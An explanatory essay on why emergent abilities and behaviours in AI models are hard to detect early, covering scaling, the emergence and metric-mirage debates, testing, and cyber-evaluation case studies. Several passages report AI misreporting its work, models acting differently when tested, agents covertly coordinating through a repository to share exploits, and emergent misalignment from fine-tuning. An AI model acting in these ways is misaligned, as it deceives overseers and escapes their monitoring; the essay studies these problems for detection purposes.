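# Why unexpected abilities and behaviour in AI models are hard to detect early

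## What early detection requires

Early detection means finding out, while there is still time to respond, that an AI model can do something its developers did not foresee or has started to act in a way they did not intend. This is difficult partly because of how developers make these models. They use a training process that adjusts billions of internal numbers, rather than writing in each ability line by line, and then learn what the model can do mostly by trying it out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), the way models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

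### Models, training and scale

A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes such a network as learning from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training changes the parameters a little at a time to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The loss for a single prediction is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the text is "the capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the loss at that word is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. Developers track the average loss over a large amount of text.

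*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists three ways in which models have grown, which are together called "scale": the amount of computation used in training, the number of parameters and the size of the training dataset. As scale increases, the loss falls so regularly that researchers have fitted formulas to it, known as scaling laws, which hold across more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so the developer cannot tell from a good forecast of it whether the model will be able to add three-digit numbers or answer questions in Persian.

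Post-training follows this first round of training. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as the refinement of a model for specific tasks, and much of the recent improvement in AI comes from this stage. Many developers then turn the model into an agent, a system that takes actions, observes the results and adjusts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that writes the prompts, calls outside tools, tracks progress and repeats the loop without a person guiding each step. Post-training and the harness both change what a system does, so a developer who tested the model before adding them has not tested the finished product.

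### How developers test

Most testing before release uses evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed criteria for a good response. In red-teaming, specialists go further and try to get past a model's safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questions, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026) explains. OpenAI also has AI agents do this kind of searching. According to its *How we measure alignment* (2026), these auditor agents change the task or the surroundings, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* (2026) describes another method, in which researchers take real, anonymised conversations that users had with an older model and have the unreleased model write the next reply.

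Testing continues while the model trains and after people start to use it. OpenAI counts how often its monitors flag misbehaviour at successive points in reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good results. It uses the counts to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. OpenAI also monitors its own staff's use of the model for real work. The company says both sources of evidence have limits, because monitors may miss misbehaviour and a rare failure may take prolonged observation to find.

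No amount of testing proves that an ability is absent. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses lying as an example. If a model lies in one test out of a hundred, testers know that it can lie, but if it lies in none, they know only that it did not lie in those hundred situations. After release, users put the model in situations that no tester thought of. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has said that a company must release a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do.

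### Emergence

Abilities that arrive without notice are usually called "emergent", a term from the study of complex systems. AI researchers commonly trace their use of it to the physicist Philip Anderson. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but argued that knowing those laws is not enough to work out how large and complex things behave. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other. One of his examples is superconductivity, the disappearance of electrical resistance in some materials at low temperature. Physicists had all the basic laws they needed to explain it for 30 years before anyone did. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, gives the everyday example that water is wet but a single water molecule is not.

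Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, brought the idea to large AI models, first in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021) and then in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022). He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in quantity, and "phase transition" only for sharp changes. Wei and colleagues adapted and narrowed his definition. They called an ability of a language model emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They argued that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability by extending the trend of the smaller models' results.

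In figures on three-digit addition that Krakauer and colleagues cite, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent. When results don't improve with model size, people can also misjudge the reason. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM, a later and larger model of the same general design, scored above chance without the changes the GPT-3 team had proposed.

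Researchers dispute how much of this suddenness comes from the models and how much from the way tests are scored. Krakauer and colleagues also object to the word "emergence". They find it used in writing about language models both for sudden jumps in test scores and for capacities that nobody trained a model to have, and they hold that neither is what Anderson meant. In complexity science, a claim of emergence requires a new and more compact description of the system, as when fluid dynamics describes a liquid without following each molecule, and the change need not be abrupt. McKenzie, who takes novelty as the mark of emergence, adds that nobody has established that unpredictability or discontinuity is necessary for it. The objection to the term seems right, but it makes little difference to someone running tests, because an ability that the smaller models' results did not predict is just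 as hard to prepare for whatever it is called.

"Emergent ability" here has the meaning Wei and colleagues gave it. "Emergent behaviour" covers anything a model does that nobody trained for or expected, whether or not it is a new ability. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (2026) describes an agent that had to list certain large lakes and cite a web page for its answer. It had the right lakes but no page to cite, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that. Agents could already put files online, so this was an emergent behaviour but not a new ability. The same disclosures included agents that used an internal software repository as a message board, where they shared the exploits that led to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

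What a model can do and what it tends to do are separate questions, and developers report on them separately. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, places the model's abilities at the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It also records a tendency: the model was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A model may have an ability and seldom use it, or may keep attempting something it cannot yet do. Either an ability or a tendency may also appear unexpectedly at a larger scale, partway through post-training, or months after release when a user connects the model to a new tool. A single round of tests just before launch cannot show when a change happened or cover what happens later.

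### The path of a warning

For a surprise of any of these kinds to lead to a decision in time, five things have to happen:

1. Change: something changes in the model.
2. Contact: a test or a monitor touches the change.
3. Signal: the result stands out from noise.
4. Reading: a person interprets the result correctly.
5. Action: someone with authority does something about it.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that does the bookkeeping for small firms by matching payments to receipts. In post-training, the company rewards the model whenever the books balance. The new version develops an unintended habit of sometimes making up a receipt number when a receipt is missing. The company can't see this habit in the figures it watches most closely, and the average score may even improve because more books now balance.

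The company runs its standard evaluation of 400 bookkeeping tasks. Each task comes with a complete set of receipts, so the habit doesn't appear and the model passes. Contact can also fail less obviously, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied behaved differently in tests than in real use.

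Now suppose a careful tester adds 200 tasks with missing receipts. The old version writes a false number in one of them, and the new version does so in three. If the true rate were still one in 200, three or more would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. The tester could reasonably attribute the increase to chance and miss the warning.

If the tester does pass the three cases on, the reviewer sees that the invented numbers have the right format, decides that the checking program must be using an old list of receipts, and closes the matter as a software bug. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a similar mistake. While testing an Anthropic model, peralice skimmed some runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating and at first thought the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that the grader was right and the model had misdescribed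 its own solutions. The post covers a couple of days' work and calls its findings tentative, but the mistake is easy to make when a model's account of itself sounds honest.

Finally, suppose the reviewer correctly identifies the problem and writes to the release manager. The manager has a launch date to meet, the average score is better than last time, and three results out of 200 are bad. He ships the product and puts the problem on the list for the next version.

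In each of these stories, the product goes on sale without a warning, and some months later an accountant discovers that some receipts do not exist. Without the company's internal records, a customer, journalist or regulator cannot tell whether the company never tested for this, saw three cases and thought they were chance, mistook them for a bug, or knew and went ahead. Until the accountant checks the books, all four stories also look the same as one in which the model never picked up the habit. A claim that a developer ignored a warning therefore needs a record of who saw what, when they saw it and what they had the power to do, because the harm is not evidence for the claim.

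The success rates of the four steps also multiply. If nine in ten of the real problems that reach each step (contact, signal, reading and action) get through it, about 66 in 100 end in a decision (0.9 to the fourth power). If perfect tests got every problem through the contact step, the total would rise only to about 73 in 100.

### Misses, false alarms and lag

A miss is a real problem that raised no warning. A false alarm is a warning with no real problem behind it. Reducing the first usually increases the second, and the bookkeeping company can illustrate why. Say it installs a monitor that gives every task a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Invented receipts tend to score high and honest work tends to score low, but the two overlap, because some honest bookkeeping looks odd and some inventions look ordinary. The company has to choose the score at which the alarm goes off. Out of 100,000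 tasks in a month, 50 of them with invented receipts, the results might look like this:

| Alarm goes off at | Real cases caught | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| 60 | 45 | 5 | 3,000 |

At the lower setting the company misses far fewer real cases, but only about one alarm in 68 is real, compared with one in six before. A reviewer who has closed dozens of empty cases in a row is more likely to close the next one too, even if it is real. This trade-off holds for a given monitor, but a better one, which separates invented receipts from odd but honest work more cleanly, can reduce both kinds of error. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, because reviewers can count them and complain about them, while a miss stays out of the statistics until the damage is discovered.

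Detection lag is the time from an event until someone who can act on it recognises it. The agent might put its first false receipt into a customer's books on 3 March, and a reviewer might understand the problem on 20 March. If the manager who can withdraw the product does not hear of it until 14 May, the lag is 72 days, not 17. Caution about false alarms can lengthen the lag. A company that wants firmer evidence than three cases in 200 may first run another 2,000 tasks, and the agent continues to do customers' bookkeeping during that time.

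## Cases in which models surprised their makers

In the documented cases, people discovered what a model could do anywhere from less than a day to about two years after it arrived. The discoverers included the developers themselves, outside researchers, a government institute, and people playing with a new product. Calling a discovery a surprise also requires evidence of what people expected beforehand, and there is usually less evidence of that than of what they found.

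### Abilities that appeared at scale

OpenAI's staff discovered what GPT-3 could do through tests they had planned. Earlier language models usually needed further training on thousands of examples before they could do a new task well. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, wanted a model that could learn a task from its prompt, which they called in-context learning. In the "few-shot" form, the prompt contains worked examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case, and the model's parameters do not change. Earlier attempts had performed poorly, scoring only 4 percent on one question-answering test. But loss had fallen smoothly as models grew, so the team thought it plausible that in-context learning would also improve strongly. To test this, they trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

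The largest model, GPT-3, learned from examples in its prompt. One task was to recover a word that had a random space or punctuation mark inserted between each of its letters. GPT-3 managed this 8 percent of the time with an instruction alone, 45 percent with one example and 67 percent with a hundred. Its developers thought such artificial puzzles were unlikely to be in the training data, but they couldn't be certain. Smaller models benefited less from the examples. Models of every size failed at some tasks, and none could reliably spell a word backwards.

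Arithmetic improved more abruptly, in other calculations as well as the three-digit additions described earlier. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right about half the time and scored under 10 percent on every other operation. GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions right, along with 94 percent of the three-digit subtractions. Its accuracy fell to about 25 percent with four digits and 10 percent with five.

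Brown and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers to arithmetic problems. They searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions, written in two common forms, and found 17. Many of the model's errors were the kind a person makes, such as forgetting to carry a 1. This is good evidence against memorisation, but the model's skill still depended on its training data. According to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a research survey, models' accuracy in arithmetic is highly correlated with how often the numbers appear in collections of text. GPT-3 had probably learned a partial method that worked better on numbers that were common in its training data.

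The GPT-3 team had predicted the general direction of the improvement but gave no figure for addition. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a particular day. They give two further examples. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing earns 25 percent, versions of DeepMind's model Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, and the version with 280 billion scored 60 percent. Google's code-writing models solved 6 percent of a set of programming problems, then 13 percent when their size doubled. The previous hundredfold increase in size had brought very little improvement. The second example is weaker, since the larger model still failed at most of the problems.

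Wei and colleagues collected several dozen cases of this kind from published work and recorded the size of model at which each ability first appeared. A selection shows how widely those sizes vary:

| Ability | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the working | LaMDA | 40 million |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
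| Judging whether its own answers are right | An Anthropic model | 52 billion |
| Truthful answers to questions that invite a false one | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Telling apart the meanings of a word in context | PaLM | 540 billion |

The size at which an ability appears can differ from one model to another. The ability to solve one set of arithmetic problems appeared in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, but in Google's LaMDA only at 68 billion. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters but a similar amount of training computation, scored higher than Gopher on the general-knowledge test. A developer who knows the size at which a competitor's model gained an ability therefore can't assume that its own model will gain it at the same size.

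Some entries on the list are also less surprising than they look. The makers of the truthfulness test chose questions that they expected GPT-3 to get wrong, so its failure to improve with size was partly a result of the test's design. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues later argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Wei and colleagues' table records when each ability appeared but includes no earlier forecasts. In most of these cases, "unpredicted" means that the smaller models' scores gave no hint of the change, not that experts tried to predict it and failed.

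### Abilities that were present but unnoticed

A finished model can have an ability for a long time before anyone gives it an input that brings it out. Ganguli and colleagues argue that whole areas of competence may stay unknown for this reason, and cite the video game AI Dungeon. Its makers had trained GPT-3 further on fantasy role-playing, but players discovered that the right inputs could get it to discuss any subject. What appeared to be only a role-playing game gave them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do.

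Chain-of-thought prompting is probably the most important discovery of this sort. Researchers found that models solved many more reasoning problems if the examples in the prompt showed the intermediate steps as well as the answers. They then found that even the examples were unnecessary, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recounts. Adding the words "Let's think step by step" before the answer was enough to get decent reasoning from a large model. Researchers published that result in 2022, two years after GPT-3. OpenAI kept refining GPT-3 in the meantime, so it is hard to know how much of the ability the 2020 version had. But using the phrase required no new training, and anyone with access to the model could have typed it.

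Two techniques that improve large language models looked useless or harmful in early tests on small ones. Wei and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting did no better than ordinary prompting until models reached roughly 100 billion parameters. In early experiments, training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and improved only much larger ones, although other researchers soon got the same benefit from smaller models with a different design. A team that tested either technique only on a small model could have had good reason to drop it without learning that it would help a larger one.

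Grant Slatton tried to build a chess player out of GPT-4, expecting it to reach about 1000 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. He gave the model long instructions, descriptions of the board and space to reason, but it lost badly to a chess program that looked only one move ahead, and he reported that GPT-4 could not play chess. On 18 September 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, Slatton (2023) announced that the new model played at around 1800, the level of a strong amateur.

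The prompt made much of the difference. Another user had advised Slatton to drop the explanations and stay close to a bare list of moves, in the notation that chess databases use. Everything Slatton had added to his first prompt to help the model had moved it further from the kind of text in which the model could play. He also suspected that the chat models played worse because they had been trained as conversational assistants. Prompting also mattered in experiments later described by Willison (2024), a software developer. Including three examples of valid moves in the prompt greatly improved a model's play, and asking it to repeat the whole game so far before choosing a move also helped.

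In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) tested a new language model within four days of its release. The model made no illegal moves in several thousand, although another user's larger trial found that about 0.3 percent of its moves were illegal. Carlini then gave the model chess puzzles in two forms with the same board position. The earlier moves came from a real game in one form and were a legal sequence that no sensible player would choose in the other. The model solved only half as many puzzles after the strange sequences.

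He suggests that the model may predict weak moves because the game looks like one between weak players, or that the odd sequence may disrupt whatever internal record it keeps of the board. Either way, two testers with the same puzzles could have reached very different estimates of how well it plays.

The result would not have surprised everyone at OpenAI. Boris Power, who worked there, had already claimed a rating of 1800 for GPT-4, and Slatton wrote that he now believed the claim. Three months later, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper by OpenAI researchers, disclosed in an appendix that GPT-4's training data had included written records of chess games, restricted to players rated 1800 or higher. The appendix does not discuss GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, but someone at OpenAI had selected strong games for a closely related model. Without the list of training data, the public could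 not have known that the company had supplied the material for the ability that surprised them.

Training data also settled much of a dispute about how a Google model came to know Bengali. In April 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that the model had taught itself the language without being trained to know it. James Manyika, a Google executive, said on the programme that after a small amount of prompting the model could translate all of Bengali. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's paper on PaLM listed Bengali among the languages in the training text, though it made up only a small fraction of one percent. Google replied that it had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate them or answer questions in them.

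The claim as broadcast was wrong, because the model had been trained on Bengali text. Google's narrower claim is more reasonable, since learning to translate from so little text would be impressive. But it is also hard to establish that a model trained on much of the web was "not trained to translate". Eleftheria Briakou and colleagues at Google later found more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences in PaLM's training text, across at least 44 languages. The model could learn to translate from these pairs even though nobody had included them for that purpose.

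### A tendency that spread from narrow training

A model can also acquire a tendency that its trainers never intended to teach. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found an example that they called emergent misalignment. A "misaligned" model acts against the intentions or interests of the people it is supposed to serve. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving it a short round of extra training on a particular kind of data. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the data consisted of 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer whose code contained a security flaw. As expected, GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming.

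*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in the original study when the researchers trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The first result rules out fine-tuning on code in itself as the cause. The second is more informative, because the answers still contained security flaws and only the reason for them had changed. The model seems to have learned something broader from giving bad code to a person who hadn't asked for it.

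Later work has reproduced the effect in other models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested two OpenAI models and two from the Chinese developer Qwen. The researchers asked each model Betley and colleagues' eight open-ended questions, 30 times per question, before and after fine-tuning on insecure code. Alignment scores fell in all four models, which makes it unlikely that the original finding was a quirk of GPT-4o's training. GPT-4o scored the answers, however, so the exact numbers depend on one model's ratings.

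Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes fine-tuning on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. The advice in each field caused more misalignment than the insecure code did, though the researchers attributed this to how they had generated the data. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, and subtle errors are also the most likely to be missed when training data is checked.

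A developer may then fail to notice the change after making it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can remove the bad answers to ordinary questions while leaving them in place for prompts that resemble the training data. In one set of experiments, the researchers mixed different amounts of insecure code into GPT-4o's fine-tuning data and drew out misaligned answers by putting the test questions in coding-related contexts, such as a code template. The average rate of misaligned answers rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some questions misalignment peaked at an intermediate share, and on others it appeared suddenly past a threshold. A tester who relied on one or two questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", could have misjudged whether the model had changed and by how much.

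In these experiments the researchers deliberately altered the models, so the results show that such a side effect can happen but give little evidence of how often it happens in commercial training. Not all unexpected tendencies arise this way. As far as the public record shows, the agents that communicated without permission before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had not been fine-tuned on insecure code.

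### A jump in hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked what AI models can do in computer security since 2023. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to control of the whole network. It would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's new model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

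How sudden the improvement looks depends on the measure. The average number of steps completed rose by six, which is a large but not bizarre increase, while complete takeovers went from none to three in ten attempts. On a separate set of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time. AISI called the model a step up from its predecessors but said performance in this field had already been improving rapidly. Anyone following that trend should have expected a model to complete the attack eventually, and would have been surprised mostly by when it happened.

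In May, AISI tested a later version of the same product, Mythos Preview. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. If the two versions were equally good at "The Last Ones", a difference at least this large in favour of the newer one would occur by chance about 18 percent of the time. The "Cooling Tower" result makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that later versions of one model can noticeably change its estimate of what the most advanced systems can do. A company that runs a safety test only once per product name would miss such changes.

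It is less clear what the results mean for real networks, because the simulation had no security monitoring and nobody defending the network, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a wider argument over the model. Anthropic considered it dangerous enough to start an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on several security tests and that its release had not caused a catastrophe. AISI's own results partly support the comparison, because GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. But the dispute is about whether Anthropic's model was uniquely dangerous. Anyone who had planned on having another year before models reached this level would have just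 as much of a problem if two companies reached it within weeks of each other.

AISI tested finished versions of the model, so its results cannot show whether Anthropic deliberately trained these skills, which affects whether "emergent" is the right word for them. If Anthropic trained the model specifically for hacking, the result might have surprised outsiders, but the company would have had good reason to test for it. The skill could also have come from general improvement in programming and reasoning, since an attack can consist largely of writing and running code. In that case, even a developer with no interest in hacking would have to test for it.

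### Forecasts against outcomes

Forecasts written down in advance are better evidence of surprise than people's memories of what they expected. In 2021, AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of model scores on several benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. One was MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. At the time, models scored below 10 percent on it even after fine-tuning, according to *Language Model Behavior*. The forecasters' central estimate was about 13 percent by the middle of 2022 and about 50 percent in 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50 percent at the end of June 2022, three years earlier than forecast.

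Minerva was a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on scientific and mathematical text. It wrote out its reasoning step by step, and Google got the top score by having it solve each problem many times and taking the most common answer. Step-by-step prompting was barely known when the forecasters made their estimates. They could have extended the existing trend perfectly and still been far off, because the improvement came partly from a new way of using the models.

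In the same exercise, forecasters slightly overestimated progress on a test of whether image-recognition systems could withstand deliberately altered pictures. They expected a score of about 70 percent, and the best system reached about 67. Progress on the other two benchmarks, in general knowledge and video recognition, was faster than expected, though by much less than in mathematics. Four benchmarks over one year are too few to establish a general bias, but the mathematics forecast was off by 37 percentage points, which would have made it of little use for planning.

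Other forecasters have overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, predicted that AI agents would score 85 percent by the middle of that year on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. In early August the best models scored about 75 percent. Kokotajlo and colleagues later estimated that progress on their measurable predictions for 2025 had been roughly two-thirds as fast as in the scenario.

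This forecast also failed by the standard applied to MATH, and anyone who had based a decision on its date would have acted too early. But the error was smaller, since models passed 80 percent before the end of 2025. The scenario's best-known prediction, an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers, was for March 2027, which has not yet arrived.

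## When a sudden gain comes from the measurement

A test score can jump even when a model's ability is improving steadily. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that this had happened in many published cases of emergent abilities, including GPT-3's arithmetic. The paper accepted that larger models do better, but disputed that the improvement was sharp and unpredictable. It attributed the apparent jumps mainly to all-or-nothing metrics, which give no credit for a nearly correct answer, but also to tests with too few questions.

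If these sudden gains come from the measurement, a developer could have predicted many of the abilities by scoring the tests differently. Changing the scoring won't help predict an ability that really does arrive abruptly.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose that as the models in one family grow, their loss on the tokens of the right answer falls smoothly. The loss at each token depends only on p, the probability the model gave to the correct token, so p rises smoothly towards 1.

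Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and that a grader accepts it only if every token is right. If an error at one token makes errors at the others neither more nor less likely, the chance of a fully correct answer is p multiplied by itself L times, or p to the power L. A grader who counts wrong tokens instead will find about L × (1 − p) of them. For an answer of ten tokens, the two ways of scoring give these results:

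| Chance that each token is right (p) | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

From one row to the next, p rises by 30, 10, 5 and then 4 percentage points, so progress on single tokens is slowing. The share of fully correct answers rises by roughly 11, 24, 25 and 30 points, so progress by that measure is speeding up.

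The same thing happens if the models follow a simple scaling law. Under the formula, when the loss on the answer's tokens halves, the share of correct answers rises to its square root. If a model family starts at p = 0.5 and every tenfold increase in size halves this loss, five successive models will get about 0.1, 3, 18, 42 and 65 percent of the answers right. The loss falls by the same proportion at each step, but someone who tested only the first two models would have little reason to expect the fourth model's score.

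Longer answers make the jump steeper and delay it. On a 100-token answer, a model that gets each token right with probability 0.95 succeeds 0.6 percent of the time, while one with probability 0.99 succeeds 37 percent of the time. Roughly the same arithmetic applies to an agent that must complete 100 steps without a mistake.

Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the answer may be a single letter. A model usually scores 1 on a question if it gives the correct option its highest probability, and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, a model whose probability for the correct one rises from 45 to 55 percent goes from no credit to full credit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which an underlying score rises gradually with scale but a test reports only whether that score has passed a threshold.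 The result can then go from 0 to 1 at the threshold. A whole test will show a jump if models pass the threshold on many of its questions at about the same size.

A small test set can hide early progress. The model in the first row of the table gets about one answer in a thousand fully right. On a test of 100 questions, it would score zero about nine times in ten, and its developer would probably conclude that it lacked the ability. On 5,000 questions, it would get about five right. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a limit of resolution, since a test of 100 questions cannot produce a score between 0 and 1 percent. All-or-nothing scoring makes the problem worse. Two models with p = 0.5 and p = 0.6 differ by ten points on single tokens, but by only about half a point on complete ten-token answers.

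The formula treats errors as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A model that solved half the problems perfectly and got every token wrong in the other half would have p = 0.5 and score 50 percent, but the formula predicts 0.1 percent. The assumption that the loss falls smoothly is more open to doubt. Scaling laws describe only the average loss, and the loss on the digits of a sum may behave differently, so researchers have to check the assumption for each task.

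### The tests on GPT-3, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on GPT-3, which OpenAI offered publicly at the time in four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked each model to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. When they gave credit only for exact answers, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits seemed to appear suddenly. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens a person would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. By this measure the models improved smoothly with size, so the difference came entirely from the scoring.

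The smaller models could have improved their edit distance without learning to add. About 60 percent of sums of two four-digit numbers have five digits, and all of those begin with 1, so a model could earn partial credit by learning that pattern alone. The researchers' other experiment is less open to this objection. They generated many more problems, kept the all-or-nothing scoring, and found that even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer, roughly as the formula predicts. The main weakness is that they tested only four models. The largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, and the experiment cannot show what happened between them.

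The second test used BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. If a jump comes from the model, it should appear under any reasonable metric. Schaeffer and colleagues checked results under 39 metrics with a formula for detecting abrupt improvement, and found possible emergence under at most five. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei compiled by hand, more than 92 percent of the BIG-bench cases used one of two metrics, exact match or multiple-choice grade.

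The 92 percent figure is less striking than it looks, because these two measures are also among the most common ways to score any test. More direct evidence came from Google's LaMDA models. The researchers rescored tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under the multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared. For the rescoring they used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities were from the truth.

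Some results on BIG-bench could also look like emergence by chance. With about 220 tasks, 40 metrics per task and 10 model families, a researcher could draw some 88,000 curves. (The paper gives the total as about a million, which is too high for those figures.) Noise alone will probably give a few of these curves a steep section.

For the third test, the researchers tried to produce jumps in models that process images, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted a reconstruction as a success only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to suddenly gain an ability the smaller ones lacked. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character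 in a group correctly. These experiments show that scoring alone can create a jump, but not how many of the jumps reported in language models arose that way.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude in the paper that some earlier reports of emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but they say they are not claiming that language models cannot have such abilities. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The experiments support the paper's narrower conclusion, since they covered a few model families and could not include private models such as PaLM and Gopher.

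### Jumps that remain when the metric changes

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that some jumps remain under a continuous metric. On a BIG-bench task that involves transcribing English into the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss itself departs sharply from its earlier trend. On another task, several metrics that give partial credit all rise steeply at the same model size. Wei also pointed to tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. A steady rise in p cannot produce that pattern, because p to the power L never falls when p rises.

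*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du, Zeng and colleagues at the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, is the most detailed reply. The researchers compared models by loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 sets of questions. They also tested their three main models, which had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, at regular points during training. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size and however long they had trained.

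On eight of the question sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. Two of the four were multiple-choice exams, MMLU (the general-knowledge test on which Gopher's score had doubled) and a Chinese equivalent. The others were a set of mathematical word problems and its Chinese translation. Du and colleagues suggest that these four were simply harder than the rest.

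Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous metrics to check whether the scoring was responsible. The probability that the models gave to the right option stayed flat until the loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, started to improve earlier, but they argue that this early improvement did not come from answering the questions better. On a test with four options and evenly distributed right answers, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100 percent has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. The second model scores better because it is less overconfident, even though neither model's answers depend on the question.

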